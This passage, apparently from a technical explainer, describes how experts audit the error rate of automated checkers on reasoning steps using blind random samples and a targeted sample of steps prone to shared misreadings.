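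For that purpose, experts have to label a random sample of accepted steps without seeing the checkers' verdicts. In the worked example, the mixture accepts 879 steps, of which 1.8% are wrong. An audit of 300 accepted steps from a long run of the same system would find about 5 errors, which gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 3.8% for the error rate. With the shared misreading, 2.7% of accepted steps are wrong, and the audit would find about 8 errors. An audit of that size can show that the error rate is below about 5%, but reliably telling the two situations apart would take thousands of labels.

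Shared misreadings are most likely to arise where the chain restates the question, defines a term or chooses a unit. Experts can look for them with less work by checking a second sample, drawn only from those steps, against the original question. This targeted sample doesn't give the overall error rate, so the random sample is still necessary.
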